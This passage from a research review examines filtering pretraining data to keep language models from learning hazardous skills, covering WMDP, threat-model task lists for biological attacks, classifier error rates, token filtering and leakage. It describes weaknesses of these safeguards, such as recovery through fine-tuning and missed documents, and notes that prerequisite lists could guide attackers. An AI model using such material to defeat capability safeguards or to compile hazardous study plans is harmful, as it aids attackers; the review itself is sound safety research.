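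These savings are far smaller than the factors of thousands or millions in the parity results. One reason is probably that the 125-million-weight model had already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Another is that a model can get part of an example right before it has learned the whole skill. A model that knows Spanish but is bad at writing questions still predicts many of the words in a Spanish question.

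Larger models seem to acquire skills in a fairly regular order. Liu and colleagues followed 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They ranked the tasks by when each model reached a fixed accuracy, and the rankings of different models had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before only one component, and in three it emerged before both.

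Those 22 exceptions count against treating the components as strict prerequisites, although some may be artefacts of the tests. The three strongest exceptions all involve giving a word's first letter, which a model might fail to do for reasons unrelated to the composite task. The 54 regular cases are also weaker evidence than they look, because Liu and colleagues removed no data, and a model might learn a composite task later merely because it is harder.

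Changing the order of the training data has had mixed effects. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that ordering text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on a test of English questions by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in models with 14 to 70 million weights and absent at 410 million. Ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on a test of superlative expressions by about 14 points. But reordering the data keeps all the intermediate steps in it, so we can infer little from these results about what happens when some are missing.

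### Withholding a skill and keeping everything around it

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that removed the training signal for a skill but kept the surrounding material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict moves in recorded chess games. Training never rewarded some of these models for correctly predicting how a player answers a check (an attack on the king). A stricter version of the experiment trained models only on games without checks.

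At the first check of a new game, the models from the stricter version were nearly as good as normally trained ones at picking, from among the legal replies, the move that the player actually made. They picked it in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for the normally trained models. Most of the skill had therefore come from ordinary chess, but the models had not learned the rule that a player must get out of check. A model that never trained on the replies gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not under attack, while a fully trained model gave such moves 2 per cent.

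Marosi and Antal then restored the withheld training signal. The models reached a fixed standard with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would need, or 3 to 8 per cent counting the warm-up steps that restarted the training. As a control, the researchers taught the same models a scrambled version of the rule, which a new model learns as fast as the real rule. The chess-trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Knowing chess therefore helped them learn this rule in particular, beyond making them quicker to learn in general.

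Other skills depended more on their own examples. In training models that read molecules as strings of characters, Marosi and Antal withheld the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, so it had learned practically nothing from the rest of the data about when to write one. Two updates after they restored the digits, the probability was 0.36. They also filtered 97 per cent of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent without the filter. It then made up half of the difference with 2.1 per cent of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

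These filters removed the most advanced step but left the intermediate ones, so the model had little left to learn. That supports the case for withholding prerequisites as well as instructions. But it also suggests that a developer would have to remove a lot, because the surrounding material that helped the chess models was mostly ordinary chess material.

### How much a real skill resembles parity

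A missing intermediate step does not make learning strictly impossible in any of the parity results, but it can raise the number of training steps beyond what any developer or attacker could run. With 20 secret positions in a row of 100, the conjectured formula gives 100¹⁹ training steps, a one followed by 38 zeros. A filter that created a gap this large in a dangerous skill would be effectively permanent, at least against someone who had only examples of the finished skill.

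Most real skills probably don't have gaps like this. Random, independent bits are close to the worst case for learning parity, and Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn it efficiently when the bits follow a more helpful pattern. Text has many such patterns. For example, a bell founder with the right alloy and a poor mould makes a better bell than one who gets both wrong, and a model that knows only about alloys can predict parts of a founder's manual. Each piece of knowledge lowers the loss a little, and that is enough for gradient descent to learn it.

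Parity also has a single known set of prerequisites. Every secret position is necessary, and a researcher who removes a partial answer knows exactly what is missing. A real skill can usually be learned in several ways, and researchers partly have to guess the steps in each. *CurLL*, for example, uses a language model to predict which of its more than 1,300 school skills build on which. Some of the predicted links run backwards, including one from a later English skill to an earlier science skill.

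Some parts of a real skill may be all-or-nothing, such as a long procedure that fails if any one step is wrong. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks in language and programming contain such parts. Researchers could test a particular skill by removing only the intermediate material, keeping the examples of the finished skill, and measuring how many more examples the model then needs. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments come closest to this. They removed the training signal from related positions, in which no check has occurred but a careless move would expose the king. This cut their estimate of what the rest of the games contributed to the skill by 63 per cent, while removing random groups of positions cut it by 19 or 33 per cent. The other 37 per cent came from positions that nobody had listed as related.

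## How do experts decide what belongs on the list?

Developers ask specialists which knowledge dangerous skills depend on, because there are no formal rules from which to derive a complete list. The specialists usually start from a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause harm. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), building one means working out who the attackers might be, what motivates them and what a model would enable them to do.

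### From a threat model to a list of tasks

Specialists then divide the harmful project into stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a biological attack into five, from the first idea to release, while *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses seven. Specialists ask what stops most people at each stage, because knowledge that removes the main obstacle helps an attacker most.

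Suppose, for example, that casting a bell takes five independent steps, and that a beginner has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of four steps right but only a 10 per cent chance with the mould. The beginner would then cast a good bell about 6.6 per cent of the time. Advice that raised the chance of a good mould to 50 per cent would make success five times as likely. Perfect advice on any one of the other steps would make it only about 1.1 times as likely, so moulds belong at the top of the list.

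But there may be no single obstacle. If the beginner has a 50 per cent chance at every step, advice that raises the chance to 70 per cent at three of them nearly triples the chance of a sound bell. Researchers disagree about which picture fits biological weapons. *The Case for ESM3* cites some who hold that an AI tool adds meaningful risk only if it can affect the chain on its own. It also cites a mathematical argument from 2020 that making several steps easier is enough, under certain assumptions about how attacks and attackers are distributed. The paper describes its ratings of which steps the tool makes easier as subjective.

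*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a much finer breakdown, but only for bacterial weapons. The researchers drafted an outline and had ten biosecurity experts correct it, which produced 9 categories of activity and 27 smaller elements. The experts then named the tasks within each element, and the researchers merged duplicates to leave 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or preferred, and noted whether it applied to every attack or only to certain agents, aims or pathways.

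The note about pathways is useful for filtering because it separates tasks that lie on every route from tasks that lie on only some. Ackerman and colleagues dropped the usual term "biothreat chain" because the experts' comments showed that the process loops back on itself and has many alternative paths. But the experts still judged one task at a time, so their judgements can't identify pairs of tasks where either one can be skipped but not both.

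To get from tasks to the knowledge they require, seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. Ackerman and colleagues merged similar questions, dropped those that anyone could easily answer without AI, and set aside those about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. These exclusions make sense for measuring what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but they would leave gaps in a list used for filtering, because a fact that anyone can look up may still be a prerequisite for a model to learn the rest.

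The right list also depends on what the attacker already knows. An experienced sculptor who wants to cast a bell may lack only the acoustics, while a beginner lacks nearly everything. Ackerman and colleagues argue that unskilled attackers deserve more attention than they have received, because they are more likely to attempt an attack and they gain more from a model's help. But unskilled attackers' questions can look just like those of harmless beginners.

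### How WMDP stopped short of the hazardous

Much of the research on filtering relies on one public list, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

The threat models came first and shaped the questions. In computer security, for example, Li and colleagues judged that attackers often struggle most to find a flaw in the target and write code to exploit it, which can take years. They devoted about 1,240 questions to that stage and only 20 to the stage before it, in which attackers gather information about the target.

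Li and colleagues did not want to publish hazardous knowledge, so they asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. If the hazardous knowledge were a complete procedure for casting a bell, a precursor might be how to cast simpler bronze objects, a neighbour how to cast a gong, and a component how to build the core of the mould. They preferred components that mainly serve attackers over those with many harmless uses. They hoped that removing this related knowledge from a model would also remove the hazardous knowledge, while sparing general science.

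Precursors and components can be prerequisites, but neighbours usually are not. Someone can learn to cast bells without learning about gongs. A question about gongs is still a reasonable test of whether a model has read a lot about casting, so WMDP is better for estimating what a model has absorbed than for identifying what a dangerous skill depends on.

The project's funding application on Manifund, a charitable grants website, lists a related risk that the consultants would write general biology and chemistry questions instead of questions about true precursors. In the finished set, 127 of the 408 chemistry questions are classed as "general knowledge", meaning the basic science of the materials concerned. Li and colleagues also tested a new unlearning method on the biology and computer security topics but not on chemistry, because they doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the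 damage to the model's general abilities. A list can therefore be good enough for measuring what a model knows even if it covers too much general knowledge to be used for unlearning.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, and Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, two more experts checked each question for sensitive content. Lawyers then helped check the set against American export controls.

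This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. If the public questions are a good proxy, a model that loses the knowledge they cover should also lose the knowledge covered by the private ones. They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and its accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but both sets came from the same project and the same threat model, so a dangerous topic left out of the threat model would be missing from both.

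WMDP has since become a standard stand-in for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around its biology section, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* still used its chemistry section in November 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of that model's pretraining data, yet the model answered 86.3 per cent of the biology questions correctly, just below the top scorer, Llama 4 Maverick, at 86.4 per cent. The filter may have missed a lot, or the model may have worked out answers from more general knowledge. It is also quite possible that OpenAI defines hazardous knowledge more narrowly than WMDP does. Outsiders can't tell without OpenAI's list.

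### Named terms and written rules

To filter training data using multiple-choice questions, a developer has to turn them into a description of the text to remove. This can be as simple as a list of named entities, such as substances, organisms, tools and techniques. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology collection. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents.

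A list of terms takes little compute to apply and is easy to inspect, but how well it works depends on how specific the terms are to the subject. Bell-founders shape a mould with a "strickle", a word that hardly anyone else uses, but their names for the mould's outer and inner parts, "cope" and "core", have other common meanings, as "virus" does. A list of terms also misses any text that describes a technique without naming it.

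The alternative is a written set of rules, sometimes called a constitution, which a person or a language model applies to each text. Li and colleagues used both forms when they collected material on computer attacks for their unlearning experiments. They searched for keywords on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 under a written rule and kept those that scored at least 9. Textbooks and other material about attacks scored highly only if they contained enough clear technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack.

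Rules like this can take account of context, which keywords cannot. But applying them takes judgement, and two readers may disagree about how much detail is "enough". This rule also catches finished instructions but misses much of the specialised knowledge behind them. In bell-founding, for example, it would catch the manuals but miss the treatise on how bronze shrinks. A rule for prerequisites would have to specify which explanations count even when nobody could act on them directly, which is much harder to write. Developers can also use either form of list to train a classifier.

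### Would other experts write the same list?

The checks on WMDP could remove bad questions, but they were not designed to reveal topics that nobody had thought of. They also don't show whether a second group of experts, working independently, would have produced a similar list. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might organise the steps differently, and that, as far as they know, nobody who develops such tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts have to reason from past cases, and a determined attacker may find a path that none of them considered.

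Evidence from other fields is not very reassuring. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking derived from recorded incidents. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the 17 risks the data covered, kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement may be no better than chance. For example, the experts ranked misinformation 13th, but it ranked 2nd in the incident data.

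The experts were not necessarily wrong, because incident records are biased toward the failures people report more readily. But specialists in weapons of mass destruction have far fewer incidents to learn from.

Experts may also disagree most where the stakes are highest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), clinical experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. Their ratings varied more for responses about suicide (a mean deviation of 0.598 points) than for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.461), probably partly because the experts differed in their tolerance for risk. Experts on weapons could easily differ in the same way over whether a topic is too dangerous to leave in. But researchers could settle by experiment whether the topic is a prerequisite, at least for harmless stand-ins.

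### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

These lists cover only knowledge that people can write down, so they may miss the knowledge whose absence stops most attackers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past biological weapons programmes, argues that the main barrier is expertise and that much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from one another. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her argument, even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into the ability to make weapons. New technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier, because they bring problems that require new expertise to solve.

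Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* illustrates the idea with the most basic task in a biology laboratory, moving liquid from one container to another. Newcomers learn the important details by watching a colleague, then pass them on the same way. Similarly, a bell-founder might judge when to pour by the look of the molten metal but struggle to explain how.

If this argument is right, the training text never contained the decisive knowledge, so filtering cannot remove it. A model also could not have learned it from that text, which would make the model less useful to an attacker even without filtering.

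In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. They examine a lone attacker who managed difficult chemical work, along with past efforts to document complex laboratory procedures. From these they identify "elements of success" in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about one hazardous procedure and judged their guidance accurate.

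The case shows that the need for tacit knowledge does not always stop a determined individual, although we can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed. The conversations are weaker evidence on this point because they show that the models could describe the procedure, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claims that a good description is not enough. A decisive test would compare how well novices do similar but harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

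Hooker and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and biological risk. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. Models have improved greatly since then, and in 2026 Anthropic reached a different conclusion, that its model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training. The disagreement may partly be one of degree, since some practical know-how does get written down. WMDP's biology questions, for instance, cover some of the knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed.

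Brent and McKelvey's view also has mixed implications for filtering. If what an attacker needs can be put into words, developers can remove text that contains it. But if success depends on skills common to technical projects in general, such as working out what went wrong and trying again, the same advice will appear in books on baking, engineering and car repair, and no developer could withhold all of that.

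A related objection is that the real obstacle is obtaining materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacle remains. These are good reasons to keep knowledge on the list, but they do not show how much protection removing it from a model would give.

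### Asking a language model for the prerequisites

Hiring experts is expensive, and a language model can suggest prerequisites for thousands of skills in a few hours. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (Le and Abel, 2025) examines how good those suggestions are. Le and Abel built a test called ESCO-PrereqSkill from the European Union's catalogue of skills and occupations. It contains 3,196 skills, each with prerequisites that experts had defined. Le and Abel gave 13 models each skill's name and description and asked them to list the foundations a learner would need.

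They scored the answers in two ways. The first converts each whole list into a string of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely the two strings align. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.7140, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest, at 0.6049. The second, BERTScore, matches each part of one list with the closest part of the other. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, at 0.8347, and the lowest score was 0.8111.

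Le and Abel conclude that the best models agree closely with the experts, but the scores are hard to interpret. BERTScore can be high even for largely unrelated phrases, and they give no score for a random list of skills for comparison. The narrow spread between the 13 models may mean the measure barely distinguishes good lists from mediocre ones. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

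Closeness in meaning is also the wrong standard for a filter. In an example that Le and Abel use to explain the task, the experts list linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and basic programming as prerequisites for machine learning. The model's list includes linear algebra, close equivalents of probability theory and basic programming, and data structures, but omits calculus. That list would be good enough for planning a course, but a developer who trusted it might withhold only data structures, the item whose loss would do the least harm, and find that their model learned machine learning anyway.

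The experts' links are also limited because they come from entries that mark one skill as "essential" for another, which could mean that people need the first skill to learn the second or that they need it to perform the second. For supervising correctional procedures, the prerequisites include staff management and safety protocols, which sound more like parts of the job than steps towards learning it.

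*CurLL* shows how difficult such errors are to detect. It used the model Gemma 3 27B to predict the links in its skill graph, then found backward links by comparing them with the order of the school years. That check cannot detect a wrong link that runs forwards. A dangerous skill has no school curriculum to check against, and a model asked for its prerequisites might refuse or, if it answered well, produce a hazardous document.

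### A list that outsiders cannot check

A list written by human experts raises the same problem, because a good list of prerequisites is also a good study plan for an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues publish their categories and elements but show the full list of 117 tasks only to vetted users, since it could serve as a blueprint. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends sharing complete threat models only with trusted groups such as government agencies and other developers, and keeping those for the most serious threats mostly private. Developers could still say publicly, in general terms, which subjects they had excluded from training.

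The need for secrecy affects what goes on a list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* explains that even gathering the most hazardous information in one place would be risky, because someone could leak or steal it. The unlearning method released with WMDP therefore targeted whole topics, which avoids compiling a precise list but removes more harmless knowledge from the model.

The public questions also give little coverage to some very dangerous areas. WMDP's questions on the final stage of a biological attack draw mainly on published history and include nothing about releasing the agents most likely to cause a pandemic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a wider pattern in which existing tests concentrate on the first of its five stages and parts of the third. There are no agreed AI tests for the last two stages, which have the gravest potential consequences.

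Outsiders then have little way of knowing whether a developer's private list is sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one framework, which relied on WMDP and in-house attempts to provoke harmful answers, did not mention outside experts vetting its methods. Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can examine the claim. Publishing such a model's test results may reveal little, but publishing the list behind its filter is riskier because an attacker could use the list to query a different model or search a library.

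## How accurately can a classifier find the listed material?

A web-sized training collection is too large for people to read, so a developer with a list of prerequisites needs a program to check each document against the list. This is usually a classifier that scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A classifier with high reported accuracy can still do this badly because the listed material is rare.

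Suppose that 100,000 of 100 million documents belong to the target class, and that a classifier has a recall of 95 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other documents. It removes 95,000 documents correctly and 999,000 wrongly, and misses 5,000. Its precision is 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or 8.7 per cent. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the classifier sorts 99.0 per cent of all documents correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9 per cent.

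If a share *p* of the documents belongs to the target class, and the classifier has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, its precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same classifier would have a precision of 91 per cent if the target class made up 10 per cent of the collection instead of 0.1 per cent. For 50 per cent precision when the share is 0.1 per cent, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 1,050. Rarity is much less of a problem in medicine, because Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18 per cent of their educational web pages as medical.

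The filter in the example deletes only 1.1 per cent of the collection, but its mistakes would be more common in subjects close to the one it targets. A filter for bell-founding would wrongly remove pages about bronze sculpture far more often than pages about tax law.

### F1 and the choice of threshold

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It equals 1 for a perfect classifier and stays close to the lower of the two figures. In the example above, F1 is 0.16, although the plain average of precision and recall is 0.52. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not be what a developer wants. Recall matters more if the missed documents could teach a dangerous skill and the wrongly removed ones are easy to replace.

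Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Glarou and Jaggi give figures for one medical classifier at three thresholds. The table adds the precision and F1 scores calculated from those figures.

| Threshold chosen to | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximise F1 | 85% | about 72% | 0.78 |
| miss very little | 99% | 45% | 0.62 |
| avoid false alarms | 51% | 94% | 0.66 |

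This classifier ranks documents very well, scoring a randomly chosen medical document above a randomly chosen non-medical one about 98 per cent of the time. Even so, none of the three thresholds gives both high recall and high precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision for the hazardous-biology classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter. Those figures are almost the same as the ones in the middle row.

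Glarou and Jaggi used the middle threshold to decide what to withhold, and the strictest one to choose documents for training the model to predict medical text badly. A false alarm does more harm in this training because it makes the model worse at a harmless subject, while withholding a document by mistake only deprives the model of that document.

The scores also depend on how documents were labelled as medical or not. Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label each of 50,000 documents five times, took the majority label, and used these labels to train and test the classifier. The language model had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that they labelled by hand. An F1 of 0.78 for the classifier therefore measures agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

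### Anthropic's search for weapons material

Medicine has plenty of labelled text, but weapons do not. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how Anthropic chose the classifier for its experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six classification methods, of five basic kinds:

- A small language model, which they fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text.
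- A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave a written set of rules and asked to flag text that broke them. A second version used rules about a different aspect of the subject.
- A comparison between two models' losses. One model had specialised in harmful text, either through fine-tuning or through examples in its prompt. If it predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful.
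- FastText, a simple program that learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words indicate harmful text. It costs orders of magnitude less to run than even the small language model.
- A list of named entities. This method, the cheapest, measures how densely the listed terms occur in a document.

The researchers had no documents that they knew to be harmful or harmless, so they generated some to compare the methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A version of the same model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had the best F1, 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model came second with 0.94. The researchers did not score the list of named entities, which was meant to catch only some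 of the harmful material.

These scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on real training data. An answer to an exam question is short and stays on its subject, while a web page may mention something hazardous once in 40 paragraphs. Harmful documents are also much rarer on the web than in a test set. If half of the test documents were harmful and the best classifier had a precision and recall of 0.96, it would have wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless documents. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 2 per cent in a collection where one document in a thousand is harmful.

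Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned small model. They also tried adding a second classifier, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its written rules or the list of named entities. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove. Reading flagged documents checks the filter's precision but doesn't show what it missed.

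The researchers then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair saw the same number of examples, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. They tested harmless ability with questions on natural science, mathematics and general knowledge, and by measuring how well the models predicted prose and computer code.

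Adding the classifier with the highest F1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a second step made the filter worse. The filtered model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter, though this small rise may be noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the generated ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so a classifier does better by learning from examples. A simpler explanation may be that the second step only re-examined what the first had flagged, in which case it could only put documents back. Adding the list of named entities brought no consistent benefit, probably because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents that used those terms.

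The researchers therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the threshold they selected, filtering reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (±0.4 points each). Guessing would give 25 per cent, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues report. None of the harmless tests showed a significant drop, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

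The filter clearly had an effect, but the unfiltered model knew too few of the answers for the test to show a large one. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, the unfiltered model knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the filtered one about 8 per cent. A larger model would know far more, and the filter might remove a larger or smaller share of that knowledge. We also cannot tell how the filtered model knew the remaining 8 per cent. The classifier may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have worked out the answers from ordinary science that the classifier was right to leave in.

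### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Any filter that removes whole documents will also remove unrelated text, however good its classifier, because many documents are only partly about the subject. Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine. Only about 23 per cent of the documents in their collection contained no medical tokens, while in 37 per cent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. In the documents that their classifier flagged, only half of the tokens were medical, so removing those documents discards as much non-medical text as medical text, even if every document was flagged correctly.

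They therefore built a classifier for single tokens. People can't label millions of tokens by hand, so they labelled them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They took one that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had language models describe and sort its features, and kept about 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features had activations on it at least four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified, so that the label could cover the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

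Running a model of that size over the entire training collection would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford instead used its labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier that needs much less. This classifier consists of two small language models, one processing text forwards and one backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a classifier based on ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model. Their document classifier scored 0.941.

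The document classifier's higher F1 does not make it the better filter, because judging whether a page is mostly about medicine is easier than judging which of its words are. When Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data filtered at many thresholds, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine.

The study tested two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking, the milder one, lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, removal gave a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, against about 30 times for document filtering. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth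 of the training compute.

Those figures make the gap look larger than a comparison of losses would. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. If loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1, for instance, a loss 1.4 times as high would mean a slowdown of about 29, and a loss 2.4 times as high would mean one of more than 6,000. The figure of 7,000 also seems to involve some extrapolation. Compute for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model used about 890 times as much as the smallest in the main experiments, which had 61 million weights. A model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would have been smaller than any in those experiments.

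Token filtering also worked when measured by tests that don't rely on loss. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On common health questions, the token-filtered models gave 10 to 20 times fewer correct answers than the unfiltered one, and their answers were much less coherent. One answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. Document filtering also made the answers worse, but by less.

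The models trained with token filtering did a little worse than the unfiltered model on biology exam questions, and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. We would expect this pattern from errors near the boundary of medicine. Rathi and Radford also had to choose where to draw that boundary. They counted virology and human physiology as medicine but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so their models could still train on a good deal of text that a doctor would call medical.

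Glarou and Jaggi later repeated the comparison on models with up to about a billion weights. They measured how much medical text an attacker must fine-tune a filtered model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. On the largest model, this took 0.23 million tokens after token filtering and 0.10 million after document filtering. Token filtering was again more effective, but only by a factor of about two. This time, it also raised the model's loss on biology questions by more than twice as much as document filtering did.

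A filtered model can still learn to decline questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with its poor ability to tell one branch of medicine from another.

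### What the missed text can teach

In an early example of text slipping through a filter, GPT-2 picked up some French from its English training documents. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the training data as about 8 million web documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, and prints some of the French that remained. In one passage a politician's French remark appears with an English translation, and in another a writer compares the English and French words for perfume. These fragments were unusually useful for learning French because many of them gave the French and its meaning side by side.

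Other English training collections had the same problem as GPT-2's. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that six supposedly English collections each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of text in other languages. The foreign share was always below 1 per cent, but in a large collection that can still be a great deal of text. One of the six, C4, had already been filtered with a classifier meant to exclude other languages.

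The leaked non-English text seems to have been useful. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on dozens of languages, partly by checking whether the models' internal activity distinguished nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, results in a language correlated with the amount of that language in the training data at about 0.6 to 0.7. Similarity to English explained less. For another model, T5, the correlation was only 0.13, probably in part because T5 cannot properly represent some non-Latin scripts. The evidence is correlational because they did not retrain any model on purely English text, and they doubt that anyone could produce a purely English collection from the web.

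It is hard to say whether a dangerous subject would leak through a filter more or less than French. French is much easier to detect than hazardous biology, since a few words identify it. But even short passages of French repeat the same common words and grammar, whereas a specialised technique may appear in only a handful of documents, and a filter that caught those would leave nothing to learn it from.

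Shilov and colleagues tested how much leakage matters by training a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. They had made the Spanish stories by translation, so they knew exactly which ones to remove and could control how many stayed in. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share remained. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text when they deliberately added errors to their classifier's output. The first added errors weakened the filter considerably, and further ones had less and less effect. Their best token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions at random would raise that to about 19 per cent. Leaving medical text in for the first 40 per cent of training also made filtering about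 ten times less effective.

Randomly flipped labels may be a poor model of a real classifier's errors. They let through a little of everything, while a real classifier with the same average recall could catch nearly all of a subject and miss one branch completely. Those errors do no harm if the branch is irrelevant, but the filter fails if the branch contains the only prerequisite whose removal would block some route to the target capability. A recall figure for each item on the list would therefore be much more informative than one for the whole subject.

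Developers can change the training to cope with documents the classifier misses. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Flagged text could adjust only that part, which they deleted after training. When the unwanted subject was Spanish, unflagged Spanish text also adjusted mainly the reserved part. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unflagged, or 144 million tokens, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. All of these models were tiny by current standards, however.

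### Can a bad classifier still make a good filter?

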